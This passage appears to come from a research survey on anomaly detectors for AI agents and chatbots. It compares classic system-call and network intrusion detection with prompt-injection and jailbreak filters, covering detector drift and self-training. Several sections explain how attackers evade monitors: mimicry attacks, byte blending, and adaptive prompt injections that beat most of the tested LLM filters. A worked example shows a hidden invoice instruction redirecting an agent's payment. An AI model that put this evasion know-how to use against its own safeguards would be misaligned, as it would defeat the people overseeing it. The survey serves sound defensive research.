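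This network depended on tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names in the test sessions, its AUROC fell to 0.67 and its FPR rose to 74 percent. Hiding some of the names during training kept the FPR between 5 and 7 percent, but the AUROC still fell to 0.79 when no names were visible. Detectors without tool names relied mainly on the length of tool responses, and an attacker may have written part of those responses.

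None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, a different collection of agent sessions. One detector, which used word frequencies, had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift itself. It had learned cues such as the token "2026", which appeared in 74 percent of the harmless training sessions but only 5 percent of the attacked ones. This is the same kind of artefact as the time-to-live values in the DARPA data.

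AlignmentCheck, a detector from Meta, did transfer. It uses a language model to read the user's request and a record of the agent's actions, then decide whether the latest action serves a goal that didn't come from the user. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88 percent of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 4 percent of harmless ones. On AgentDrift, where some harmless sessions resemble attacks, it flagged 31 percent of the harmless ones. Checking actions against the user's goal transferred better than learned patterns did, but the false-positive rate still depended heavily on the data.

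### System calls from an agent's tools

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned to system calls in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded the calls that an agent's tools made to the operating system in 4,047 sessions, together with the prompts, messages and tool descriptions. They computed 57 features from the system calls, mostly counts and rates, and 29 from the other records.

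They tested the detectors on attack families missing from the training data. Decision trees had an AUROC of 0.75 with the system-call features alone and 0.85 with both sets. Models that read the system calls in order did worse than models that used the counts. Stide had relied on order, but the order may be less regular for an agent than for sendmail, because an agent's tools run many different programs in many combinations.

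System calls and the agent's own records complement each other. In one attack, a tool secretly copied passwords or keys into a log file. Ten detectors, this time with similar attacks in their training data, had an average AUROC of 0.98 on system calls and 0.59 on the agent's own records, where the theft never appeared. For injections in retrieved documents, the average was 0.70 on system calls and 0.91 on the agent's records, because such an attack may change only the text that the agent reads and writes.

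Falco, a signature tool that watches system calls on servers, did little better than chance with its standard rules, with an AUROC of 0.57. The AUROC of one detector that used learned features fell to 0.66 on sessions from a different agent program, mainly because it had relied on the number of temporary files. The original program always created some, but the new one often created none.

### Rules learned from normal runs

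*TraceAegis* is closer to the original idea of anomaly detection because it learns only from normal runs. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested it on two agents with fixed workflows. One directs patients to hospital departments based on their symptoms, and the other submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer.

The method has four steps:

1. Give each tool a level according to how early it appears in normal runs. Tools that can appear in either order get the same level.
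2. Split each run into short units that move down through the levels. A run that sends a patient to both orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, so it doesn't matter which department came first.
3. Have a language model write a rule for each kind of unit, such as which symptoms may lead to orthopaedics.
4. Split each new run in the same way. Raise an alarm if a unit is unfamiliar, or if the language model finds that a familiar unit breaks its rule.

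The first check in step 4 uses only the sequence of calls, while the second also uses their content. For each agent, Liu and colleagues created 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences, and the other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as a patient with back pain being sent to psychiatry. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, with FPRs calculated from the published precision and accuracy.

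| Agent | Unfamiliar sequences caught | Familiar sequences caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 141 of 150 | 148 of 150 | 3% |
| Purchasing | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 7% |

Without TraceAegis, DeepSeek-V3 caught only 113 and 84 of the abnormal runs with familiar sequences, so a written description of normal behaviour helped a great deal. Without the first two steps, the rules mixed up departments, and accuracy for the hospital agent fell from 97 to 71 percent.

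The detection rates are high for a method trained without any attacks. But if one run in 1,000 were abnormal, fewer than 3 percent of the alarms for the hospital agent would be real. Many of the test cases also resemble malfunctions more than attacks, since sending a patient with a back problem to psychiatry doesn't obviously benefit anyone. Liu and colleagues also ran a more realistic test at a technology company, where testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences, including one in which the agent wrote its report before checking the results. Liu and colleagues didn't give a false positive rate for the company's normal runs.

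### Mistakes and routine work

A run may also be unusual because the agent is doing its job badly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out in *TrajAD* to detect such mistakes rather than attacks. They started with correct runs from 13 tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and web browsing. For each abnormal example, they inserted an error into a correct run and had a language model continue from there. The agent might use the wrong tool, repeat a step or carry on after finishing the task. The resulting dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them abnormal.

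They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to classify runs as normal or abnormal and to locate the first error in the abnormal ones. Its precision and recall (another name for the TPR) were about 82 to 83 percent, and it correctly identified and located the error in 54 percent of cases. Before the training, its recall was 69 percent and it located the error in 6 percent. The trained model also detected errors well in a type of task missing from its training data, though it was worse at locating them.

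Pointing to a step would help an operator investigate an alarm. But the trained model probably flags about one normal run in six, and many of its correct alarms would be for clumsy work rather than attacks. An agent that repeats a search four times wastes money, but a security analyst would learn nothing from the alarm. The mail loop that Forrest and colleagues recorded in 1996 caused the same confusion between a fault and an attack.

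Training mostly on attacks can cause the opposite problem. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a security-focused language model on 80,851 examples, an estimated 90 percent of which concerned attacks. The model answered 74 percent of multiple-choice security questions correctly, but it labeled ten of 15 harmless agent runs malicious, an FPR of 66.7 percent, and the other five suspicious. Zavrak cites this result in a review of earlier detectors.

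The false alarms included routine work. One agent queried a database, made a PDF and e-mailed the report, which the model described as stealing data. Another checked disk space and recorded the result, which the model described as trying to exhaust the machine's resources. The model labelled only 9 of 15 attacks malicious, a slightly lower share than for harmless runs. One of the other six attacks read `/etc/passwd` and sent the contents to an outside address, which a simple signature could have caught.

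Del Rosario then told the model that most business workflows are harmless and gave it examples, but the results didn't change. With only 15 harmless runs, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 85 percent. Any rate in that range would make the detector useless for automatic blocking, as Del Rosario also concludes. A data theft can use the same tools in the same order as a monthly report, and differ only in whether the recipient should have the data.

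### An invoice agent with five sequences

Distinguishing normal from abnormal runs is easier when an agent has one narrow job. Imagine an agent that handles a company's invoices with eight tools. Its designer permits five sequences of calls:

| Situation | Permitted sequence |
|---|---|
| Invoice matches an order | `read_invoice`, `find_order`, `schedule_payment`, `archive` |
| Amount is wrong | `read_invoice`, `find_order`, `ask_manager` |
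| No order exists | `read_invoice`, `find_order`, `email_supplier` |
| Company has already paid | `read_invoice`, `find_payment`, `archive` |
| Supplier sends a reminder | `read_reminder`, `find_payment`, `email_supplier` |

Eight tools allow 4,680 sequences of up to four calls, and nearly all of them are missing from the list. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to e-mail the company's price list to the sender. The agent calls `read_invoice` and then `email_supplier`. The agent has used both tools before, but this sequence isn't on the list, so the detector raises an alarm. It can do this without an earlier example of the attack and without analysing the hidden text.

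Now suppose the hidden text says that the supplier has a new bank account. The agent reads the invoice, finds the order, schedules the payment and archives the invoice. This sequence is the first one on the list, but the money goes to the attacker. Zavrak's classifier usually missed this kind of change to arguments.

The designer can stop this attack with a second rule requiring the account number to match the one in the company's register of suppliers. The rule depends on the content of the call, but checking it takes only an exact comparison. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a more general approach, which records whether each argument came from the user's prompt or from a tool's output, and whether that output was trustworthy. In this example, the new account number would have come from an untrusted invoice. The system's first layer allows or blocks clear cases and passes ambiguous ones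 to a further check.

The list will also cause false alarms. If a supplier sends a credit note, the agent may call `read_invoice`, `find_payment` and `ask_manager`, a sensible sequence that is not on the list. Suppose 20 of 2,000 harmless runs a month fall outside the list, and 15 of those involve credit notes. If the detector also catches one attack a month, about 5 percent of its alarms are real. If the designer adds a sixth sequence for credit notes, false alarms fall to five a month and the share of alarms that are real rises to 17 percent. Precision is still low, but one person can easily review six alarms a month.

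### Agents with open-ended work

A general assistant has no comparable list. In one morning, it may plan a trip, repair a spreadsheet and look for a plumber, and each task may need a sequence of calls it has never used before. A detector trained on last month's runs would flag much of this work. One new rule removed most of the earlier false alarms because the credit notes kept coming back. Correcting one of the assistant's false alarms would do little to prevent the next, since the next user will probably ask for something else.

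The experiments are mostly consistent with this reasoning, but none compares narrow and general agents directly. TraceAegis did well on two agents with fixed workflows. Zavrak's classifiers did worse on the dataset with 2,084 tools than on the one with 34, but those datasets also differ in their attacks and session lengths. The clearest evidence comes from Abbasi and colleagues, who changed only which tool names the detector could recognize and found that its false alarms multiplied.

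A company that permits an agent only five sequences of calls could largely leave the order of the calls to an ordinary program, which is one objection to narrow agents. The language model is still useful for interpreting the documents, because invoices come in many layouts and suppliers write in their own words. If ordinary software enforces the sequence, the list of permitted sequences is no longer really an anomaly detector, because the software can refuse any other call before it runs.

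Another objection is that customers want agents mostly for work that nobody has planned in advance, which makes Sommer and Paxson's advice to choose a narrow scope harder to follow. An operator can still divide some of the work, for instance by letting a restricted agent handle payments and leaving research to a general agent that can't spend money. A list of normal action sequences offers little protection for the general agent, so a detector has to judge whether each action serves the user's request.

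## Tests against attackers who adapt to the detector

Most of the experiments so far used attacks that nobody had altered to evade the detector being tested. A serious attacker can study the detector first and change the attack until the detector misses it. Researchers began testing system-call detectors this way in about 2002, and a large study in 2025 tested language-model defences the same way. Most of the detectors failed in both fields.

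### When an attack can pass as normal

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, described evasion in terms of the set of all event sequences that achieve the attacker's goal and the set of all sequences that the detector accepts without an alarm. An attacker can go undetected by using any sequence that belongs to both sets, and a mimicry attack is impossible if there is no such sequence.

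Suppose a program can take four actions, A, B, C and D, and its normal runs are BCA and AD. A detector that works like stide with a window of two accepts only the pairs of neighbouring actions in those runs, which are BC, CA and AD. An attacker does harm by making the program take action C and, at any later point, D.

| Sequence | Achieves the goal | Passes the detector |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | No | Yes |
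| C, D | Yes | No |
| C, B, D | Yes | No |
| C, A, D | Yes | Yes |

The last sequence passes because both of its pairs are familiar, although D never followed C in a normal run. The attack works only if A doesn't interfere with it. If A undid the effect of C, no sequence would be in both sets. The overlap would also disappear if the first normal run had been B, C, B. The familiar pairs would then be BC, CB and AD, and no chain of them would lead from C to D.

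Wagner and Soto found that almost any system call can serve as harmless filler, like A in the example. For instance, a program can ask to open a file that doesn't exist. The request fails and changes nothing, but the detectors they knew of recorded only that the program made the call. Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and roughly what it has learned, since copies of the same program behave similarly on different machines.

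### A disguised attack on a file server

Wagner and Soto tested the idea on pH, a detector that Somayaji and Forrest developed from the same method as stide. They trained it on two days of large downloads from a file server, then picked a published exploit more or less at random. The exploit made 15 system calls and ended by opening a shell, which lets an intruder type commands with full control of the machine. pH detected the exploit in its original form.

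Wagner and Soto then used a program to search for a sequence in both sets. It found none, because the attack used three calls that an intruder couldn't reach through familiar sequences alone. They therefore changed the attack by hand. The new version used eight calls to add a secret administrator account to the password file instead of opening a shell. The program then found a sequence of about 135 calls, all but eight of them filler. It contained no unfamiliar windows, so a stricter alarm threshold wouldn't have caught it.

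The search took only a few hours once the software was ready. But Wagner and Soto never ran the finished exploit. They checked the sequence with stide, which is stricter than pH. They also tested only one exploit, one server program and one detector. They considered this enough to show that the risk existed, but not how large it was.

### Call arguments and program state

Stide ignores the arguments of system calls, so it can't distinguish opening a routine library file from opening the password file. *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments* (Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues, 2003) described a detector that checks those arguments. According to *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006), this detector caught Wagner and Soto's attack because filler calls often have very odd arguments. An attacker could look for filler calls with more ordinary arguments, but the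 call that opens the password file would still have to name that file.

Other detectors checked the program's state at each system call, including which instruction made the call and which functions were waiting to resume. This stopped injected code from making those calls directly. An intruder could still jump to a legitimate instruction that made the call, but control would then return to the original program. Since most attacks need several calls, this seemed to limit intruders severely.

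Gao, Reiter and Song, in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, described a way around it, but the attacker had to prepare the attack by hand. Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005), in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, automated the preparation with a tool that analyses a program's machine code and works out which values in memory to change so that the program later jumps back to the injected code. They used it to attack three small sample programs protected by two detectors of this kind, and neither raised an alarm.

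They also ran the tool on three widely used servers, starting from 100 random points in each. It found a way to regain control from 83 of the points in the Apache web server, 93 in a file server and 88 in a mail server. Checking all 100 points took 12.4 seconds for Apache and under two seconds for each of the others. This was only one step of an attack, but the intruder's remaining problem was to find an order of calls that the detector would accept, which Wagner and Soto had already shown how to do.

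*Automated discovery of mimicry attacks* describes a search that starts from the unsafe state the attacker wants to bring about, such as a changed password file. The search automates some of the rewriting that Wagner and Soto had done by hand. *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks* (Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi, 2007) showed that defenders could use a map of the possible paths through a program to defeat Kruegel and colleagues' technique.

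### Blending in with normal bytes

In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues adapted an attack to evade PAYL, the detector based on byte frequencies. They replaced the attack's most common bytes with the most common bytes in normal traffic, then added padding to correct the remaining differences. A short decoder sent with the attack restored the original code on arrival.

In the example of PAYL with only three byte values, an attacker can use padding to reduce a packet's distance from the mean to zero. The mean frequencies were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a packet with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 was 7 units away. If that packet has 100 bytes, it contains 60, 30 and 10 of the three values. Adding 6 bytes of the second value and 14 of the third gives 60, 36 and 24 out of 120, which matches the mean frequencies exactly. The padded packet still contains every byte of the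 attack.

Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their department, more than four million packets, and let the attacker learn from a different day's traffic. The attacker needed only 8 to 14 packets to estimate the normal byte frequencies well enough. An older evasion tool, which padded its attacks but didn't substitute bytes, produced packets with much higher anomaly scores.

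The blended attack got through even when the threshold was strict enough to flag 10 percent of normal packets, but it had to be spread over more packets. With 418-byte packets, the attack needed 5 packets at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent and 17 at 10 percent. With 1,460-byte packets, it needed 1 at the lower rate and 3 at the higher.

In the earlier tests, a version of PAYL that counted pairs of bytes did only marginally better than one that counted single bytes, because the threshold had to be very high to avoid false alarms. Fogla and Lee (2006) proved that finding the best possible blend is in general NP-complete, so an exact solution can take impractically long. But an attacker needs only a good blend, and Fogla and Lee noted that standard solvers can find one.

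Fogla and colleagues thought that other detectors that look for executable code inside a packet might still catch a blended attack. They also suggested counting pairs of bytes a randomly chosen distance apart, so that the attacker would have to guess the distance.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

A feature constrains an attacker only to the extent that changing it makes the attack less effective, which explains all of these results. Changing the byte frequencies required a few extra packets. Changing the order of system calls required adding some filler calls and, in Wagner and Soto's test, giving up the shell. But the attacker can't change the name of the password file, because an attack that opens another file doesn't add the secret account.

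The same reasoning applies to detectors of attacks on AI. A perplexity filter hinders an algorithm that produces gibberish, but someone who writes a jailbreak in plain English can keep the perplexity low without weakening the attack. In the invoice agent example, checking the order of tool calls didn't constrain the fraudster, but checking the account number did, because the fraudster gains nothing from a payment to the real supplier's account.

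Attackers may also be able to evade content features. They can't change the account number without changing where the money goes, but a classifier's estimate of whether a text is hostile depends partly on wording. If an attacker can find other wording that has the same effect on the protected model and that the classifier rates as harmless, they can evade the classifier as easily as a check on byte count.

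### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three of the defences added instructions to the prompt, three retrained the model on attacks, four were filters, and two used a hidden test to check whether an injection had influenced the model. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

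Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argued that these figures came from tests using fixed collections of old attacks or general attack programs not adapted to the defence. For each defence, they chose the attack methods most likely to work. Some were automated and repeatedly revised an attack in response to feedback. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

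The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. Against one model trained to resist injections, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time and adapted attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time. Repeated attempts defeated MELON, one of the defences with a hidden test, in 76 percent of cases when the attack program had no information about the defence, and in 95 percent when it had a full description.

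### How the filters did

Three of the four filters (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small language models that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a commercial Google product. Because the first three learned from labelled attacks, their failures are only indirect evidence about anomaly detectors.

Nasr and colleagues tested the filters on AgentDojo, where an agent does office tasks and some of the data it reads contains an injection. The automated attack had up to 800 tries at each of 80 cases and received the filter's score as well as its verdict. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The last column is the median number of tries to the first success, excluding cases where the attack never succeeded.

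| Filter | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PromptGuard and Model Armor did little even against the fixed attack. PIGuard did best against both fixed and adaptive attacks, but with it the agent completed only about half as many of its users' tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubted that the filters would stay even modestly robust if an operator reduced their false alarms to a practical level. Many of the successful injections weren't obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of harmless text. The more varied the harmless text a filter has to accept to avoid false alarms, the more room an attacker has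 to mimic it.

The choice of model also mattered. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a filter. The adapted attack succeeded in 75 percent of cases both without a filter and with PromptGuard, in 56 percent with Model Armor and in 49 percent with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues also reported that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. Attackers may also be able to evade detectors that read a model's activations, since changing a prompt also changes the activations it produces.

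Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful, because they are easy to install and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Such attacks may be common. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web followed a few templates, though their search was more likely to find repeated phrases.

The study left out systems that plan an agent's tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. These systems restrict what the agent can do instead of recognising attacks, like software that allows the invoice agent only five sequences. In most of the test cases, an injection would fail against them by design, but they suit only a limited range of tasks.

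### Large budgets and many tries

Few real attackers have the resources of three leading AI companies. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how easily. By their standard, a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in 24 hours.

The size of the budget seems to have mattered little for the filters, however. The automated attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro the median success took fewer than 50. People could also succeed without a large computing budget. The competition and the automated attack had 29 cases in common. The participants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the automated attack succeeded in 69 percent. Among participants who attempted every case, the best succeeded in 75 percent.

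A more serious objection is that a real attacker may get only a few tries, because a few alarms could cost them their account. Most submissions in the competition failed. In the challenge that used PromptGuard, between 1 and 24 percent of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. If each try had an independent 10 percent chance of success, an attacker with five tries would succeed at least once 41 percent of the time, and an attacker with 50 tries more than 99 percent of the time. The competition and the automated tests had no penalty for a failed try, so they don't show how much protection a ban would give. A failed try also doesn't always cause an alarm, because the model may ignore an injection that the filter has missed.

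A ban threatens some attackers more than others. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot may need an account with the company that runs it, but someone who writes a hostile web page doesn't. Attackers can also practise against a public filter on their own computers, although it's harder to copy the rest of the system. Wagner and Soto did their whole search in advance, so an intruder using their method would only have to send the target the finished attack.

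Keeping the filter's score secret would make it harder for attackers to practise, but it wouldn't stop them from evading the filter. Participants in the competition didn't know which challenges had a defence, and they still beat every one.

### Weaker or more expensive attacks

Disguising an attack to evade a detector may limit what the attacker can do. Wagner and Soto had to give up the shell. *A practical mimicry attack against powerful system-call monitors* (Parampalli, Sekar and Johnson, 2008) described a simpler kind of mimicry that required only skills and technology attackers already had. It couldn't produce a shell with full control either, but Parampalli and colleagues judged it sufficient for the goals of cybercriminals at the time.

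The AI filters made attacks somewhat harder, raising the median number of tries from 13 to between 21 and 46. The adapted injections still had their main effect, because Nasr and colleagues counted a success only when the agent carried out the attacker's task. But an attack could count as a success even if the agent didn't finish the user's task, so some of the attacks might have made the user suspicious.

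There is less evidence on whether disguising a jailbreak weakens it. Tehabsim and colleagues found usable help in few of the harmful answers they checked, but nobody had adapted the attacks that produced those answers to evade a detector.

### Defences that remain useful when attackers can evade them

Inoue and Somayaji argued that researchers had paid too much attention to mimicry. Attackers can also evade virus scanners and firewalls, but people use these tools widely because they stop many common attacks with little trouble. They thought anomaly detectors remained uncommon mainly because the detectors needed training and people expected them to raise many false alarms. Somayaji had a stake in the argument because he had helped develop pH, the detector that Wagner and Soto evaded.

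They pointed out that this kind of mimicry requires an attacker to inject code into a program. Only one of the attacks in Forrest and colleagues' original experiments injected code. The others mostly exploited mistakes or risky features in the existing code, which gave the attacker much less freedom to choose the order of calls.

Checking more features makes it harder for an attack to pass as normal behaviour. But normal behaviour can then take more forms, so the detector needs more training and tends to raise more false alarms. Some researchers avoided false alarms by working out a program's permitted behaviour from its code, but such a detector accepts any attack that follows a legitimate path through the program. Inoue and Somayaji preferred to combine several simple detectors, each tuned to raise few false alarms even if it missed more attacks.

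Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss a filter just because a determined attacker can beat it. An adaptive test estimates what such an attacker can do, while a test with fixed attacks is closer to what happens when people copy old attacks. Which result matters more to an operator depends on how many attackers adapt, which neither test measures.

That share could also rise as a detector becomes popular. Wagner and Soto noted that many attacks come from ready-made scripts, so one skilled author can add a disguise that others then use. Servers commonly restrict programs to one part of the file system. The exploit Wagner and Soto tested already included a routine for escaping this restriction, and many unrelated exploits contained the same code.

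## Studies of detectors over time

A detector can lose accuracy even if no attacker studies it, because users find new tasks for the system it monitors, attackers adopt newer techniques, and operators update the system. Several studies that followed detectors over months or years test the prediction that detectors decay as use changes.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose the library puts a crude detector in front of its chatbot to flag any message longer than 300 characters. Most jailbreaks at the time are long role-play scripts, so the detector works fairly well. The table shows how three later changes could affect its results on 1,000 harmless messages and 100 jailbreaks if the threshold stays at 300.

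| Situation | Harmless messages flagged | Jailbreaks flagged | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 80 | 1% | 80% |
| Readers begin to paste in passages from books | 60 | 80 | 6% | 80% |
| A short jailbreak becomes popular | 10 | 30 | 1% | 30% |
| The chatbot adds earlier messages to each new one | 400 | 98 | 40% | 98% |

A change in harmless use raises the FPR, and a change in attacks lowers the TPR. In the last row, users and attackers behave as before, but the library has changed the system so that every input is longer, which raises both rates. Replacing the language model also changes the system. A detector that reads the model's internal state would then need a new threshold, because its scores come from that model.

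*Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury et al., 2020) distinguishes three kinds of change in the data. Covariate shift is a change in how often certain features, such as long messages, occur. Label shift is a change in the base rate, which affects precision but not the TPR or FPR. Concept drift in the strict sense means that the same features come to indicate something else, as when a new attack has exactly the features of harmless input. Security researchers usually call all three concept drift, because telling how much each contributes to a detector's errors is often very hard.

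### Web applications that change their forms

Anomaly detectors are especially vulnerable to changes in harmless use because they model it. In *Protecting a Moving Target*, Maggi, Robertson and colleagues measured how quickly such changes happen on the web. They visited one page on each of 2,264 public websites every hour from late January to mid-April 2009. In those eleven weeks, 41 percent of the sites changed the number of forms on the page and 29 percent changed the number of input fields.

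A software update can make ordinary requests look like attacks. Suppose a forum accepts dates only in the form "3/12/2009", and the detector learns that the date field contains digits and slashes. A new version also accepts "now" and "3 May 2009 3:00". The detector then flags every request that uses the new formats until somebody retrains it, but clean training data for the new version doesn't exist yet.

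Maggi and colleagues addressed this by having the detector read the pages the application sends out. If a page contains a form with a new field called "tz" for the time zone, the next request that includes "tz" is probably legitimate, so the detector creates a profile for the field and doesn't raise an alarm. If the form offers a fixed list of values, the detector can learn those too.

They tested this on recorded traffic from 823 web applications, with 58.7 million requests, and added 1,000 attacks. They also inserted artificial updates into the recordings, so that they knew exactly what had changed:

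| Change | Anomalies it caused | False alarms after reading the pages |
|---|---|---|
| New sequences of pages | 6,749 | 0 |
| New fields | 6,750 | 0 |
| New kinds of value in old fields | 5,785 | 4,821 |

The method removed 75 percent of the false alarms. At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 97 percent of the attacks and flagged about one in 700 harmless requests. The results for new pages and fields look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Maggi and colleagues edited the recorded pages so that they indicated each new page and field. Real applications sometimes build their forms with scripts, which the detector couldn't interpret. The method also did little to reduce false alarms from new values in free-text fields, where the page doesn't specify what people may type.

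### Malware classifiers tested on later apps

Classifiers trained on labelled attacks also become less accurate over time, but researchers can easily overlook this. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-tested two well-known classifiers that sort Android apps into harmless and malicious ones. The tests used 129,728 apps dated from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malicious. One classifier looks for particular features in an app's code, and the other models which functions call which.

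The usual test splits the apps at random into a training set and a test set. Malicious apps come in families of close relatives, so a random split nearly always puts some members of each family in the training set. The classifier therefore learns from families that, in real use, wouldn't have appeared yet. Pendlebury and colleagues instead trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The F1 score, which combines precision and TPR into one number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.91 to 0.58 for the first classifier and from 0.83 to 0.32 for the second.

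They proposed three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. The harmless and malicious examples must come from the same period.
3. The share of attacks in the test set must be close to the real share.

If a study breaks the second rule, its classifier can tell old apps from new ones instead of harmless apps from malicious ones, for instance by which version of Android's functions they use. The token "2026" in AgentDrift is a similar clue, because it identified harmless sessions.

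Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a score for how well a classifier performs over time, the area under time (AUT). It is roughly the average of the monthly results, with the first and last months counting half. If a classifier's F1 score is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, its AUT is (0.45 + 0.7 + 0.25)/2, or 0.7. Over 24 months, a neural network had the highest AUT of three classifiers, at 0.64, and the classifier with the best published result had the lowest. The first classifier did better than the neural network in the early months. An extended version of the paper, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining.

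### Recognizing an ageing classifier

Operators usually learn that a classifier has become less accurate over time only after someone has labelled its mistakes. In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) tried to detect this decline earlier, without needing labels for new items, by checking how well each new item fits the training examples of the class the classifier assigned to it.

When the classifier calls a new app harmless, Transcend gives the app a strangeness score, such as its distance from typical harmless apps, and compares that score with those of known harmless apps. If only four of 200 known harmless apps are at least as strange, the new app's p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. If the p-value is below a chosen limit, Transcend rejects the classifier's decision and sets the app aside for an analyst. A growing number of rejections suggests that the classifier needs retraining.

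In one test, an Android classifier trained on apps from 2010 to 2012 caught only 1,610 of 4,500 malicious apps, or 36 percent, in a collection that ran to 2014. Transcend set aside 2,386 of the malicious apps, all of which the classifier had missed, along with 241 harmless ones. The classifier caught 76 percent of the malicious apps that remained. After retraining with the set-aside apps, correctly labelled, it caught 94 percent of the malicious apps in a new batch and flagged 1.9 percent of the harmless ones.

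However, an analyst would have had to examine 29 percent of all the apps. About nine in ten of the rejected apps were malicious, but so was half of the test set. If malicious apps were rare, most of the rejected apps would be harmless. Barbero and colleagues criticized the original evaluation as biased and the method as too slow to be practical. They developed faster versions, which did better than other rejection methods on apps from a five-year period.

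### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study for chatbots. Its dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot.

The jailbreaks came mainly from two sources. About 900 were dated examples from sites such as Reddit and Discord, which Piet and colleagues checked by hand. Another 3,000 were samples of 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. Piet and colleagues used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate each template's votes on every day, and drew ten jailbreaks a day. Half the draws favoured templates with many votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured templates that were gaining votes, to imitate experienced users. They then added a different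 harmful request to each template.

The detector was a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, trained to classify prompts. When trained only on the first month of data, it missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Its confidence fell gradually.

This decay is much slower than in the malware study. Even in the last month, the old detector caught 94.5 percent of jailbreaks at an FPR of 0.1 percent. The best detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught 42 percent at an FPR of 1 percent, on a different and more varied set of attacks. The old detector's high TPR at such a low FPR, measured on harmless prompts from real users, is evidence against the prediction that false alarms will be the limiting factor. But it was trained on labelled jailbreaks, and most of the test jailbreaks repeated a few dozen templates, so its task was close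 to that of a signature detector.

### Retraining on a detector's own labels

The obvious remedy for drift is to retrain the detector every week on new prompts, but people would first have to label them. Piet and colleagues tried self-training, in which the detector provides the labels:

1. Train the detector on one month of prompts that people have labelled.
2. Let it classify all the prompts that arrive in the following week.
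3. Add those prompts to the training data, and treat the detector's verdicts as correct.
4. Retrain the detector, and repeat from step 2.

Self-training can work if attacks change gradually. The detector still labels a new jailbreak correctly if it reuses most of an old one, and training on the unfamiliar phrases then helps the detector recognize the next version. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, weekly self-training reduced the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole test period from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent, and retraining with correct labels did no better.

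Drift affected misses much more than precision. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about half of the alarms would be real with or without retraining. But out of 1,000 jailbreaks, the old detector would miss about 42 and the self-trained detector about three.

Self-training worked less well when the detector started with little labelled data. The next table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.3 percent for detectors that began with one week of labelled prompts. Without retraining, the TPR was 95.5 percent.

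| Retraining | With correct labels | With the detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Every month | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |

At the longest interval, self-training did not improve the detector. It also did not help when Piet and colleagues saved computation by retraining on only the half of the prompts the detector was least certain about. At an FPR of 1 percent, this version caught 97.8 percent of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the detector they never retrained. Another version saved computation by training only the last part of the model. It also got slightly worse when it trained on its own labels, though it did very well with correct ones.

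### Testing a prompt by its effect

Self-training can't help much with an attack that looks nothing like the earlier ones. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector, which they called active monitoring. It has no training phase and checks whether a suspected jailbreak works:

1. Let the chatbot answer the prompt, and continue only if a moderation program rates the answer as harmful.
2. Have a language model separate the harmful request from the text around it.
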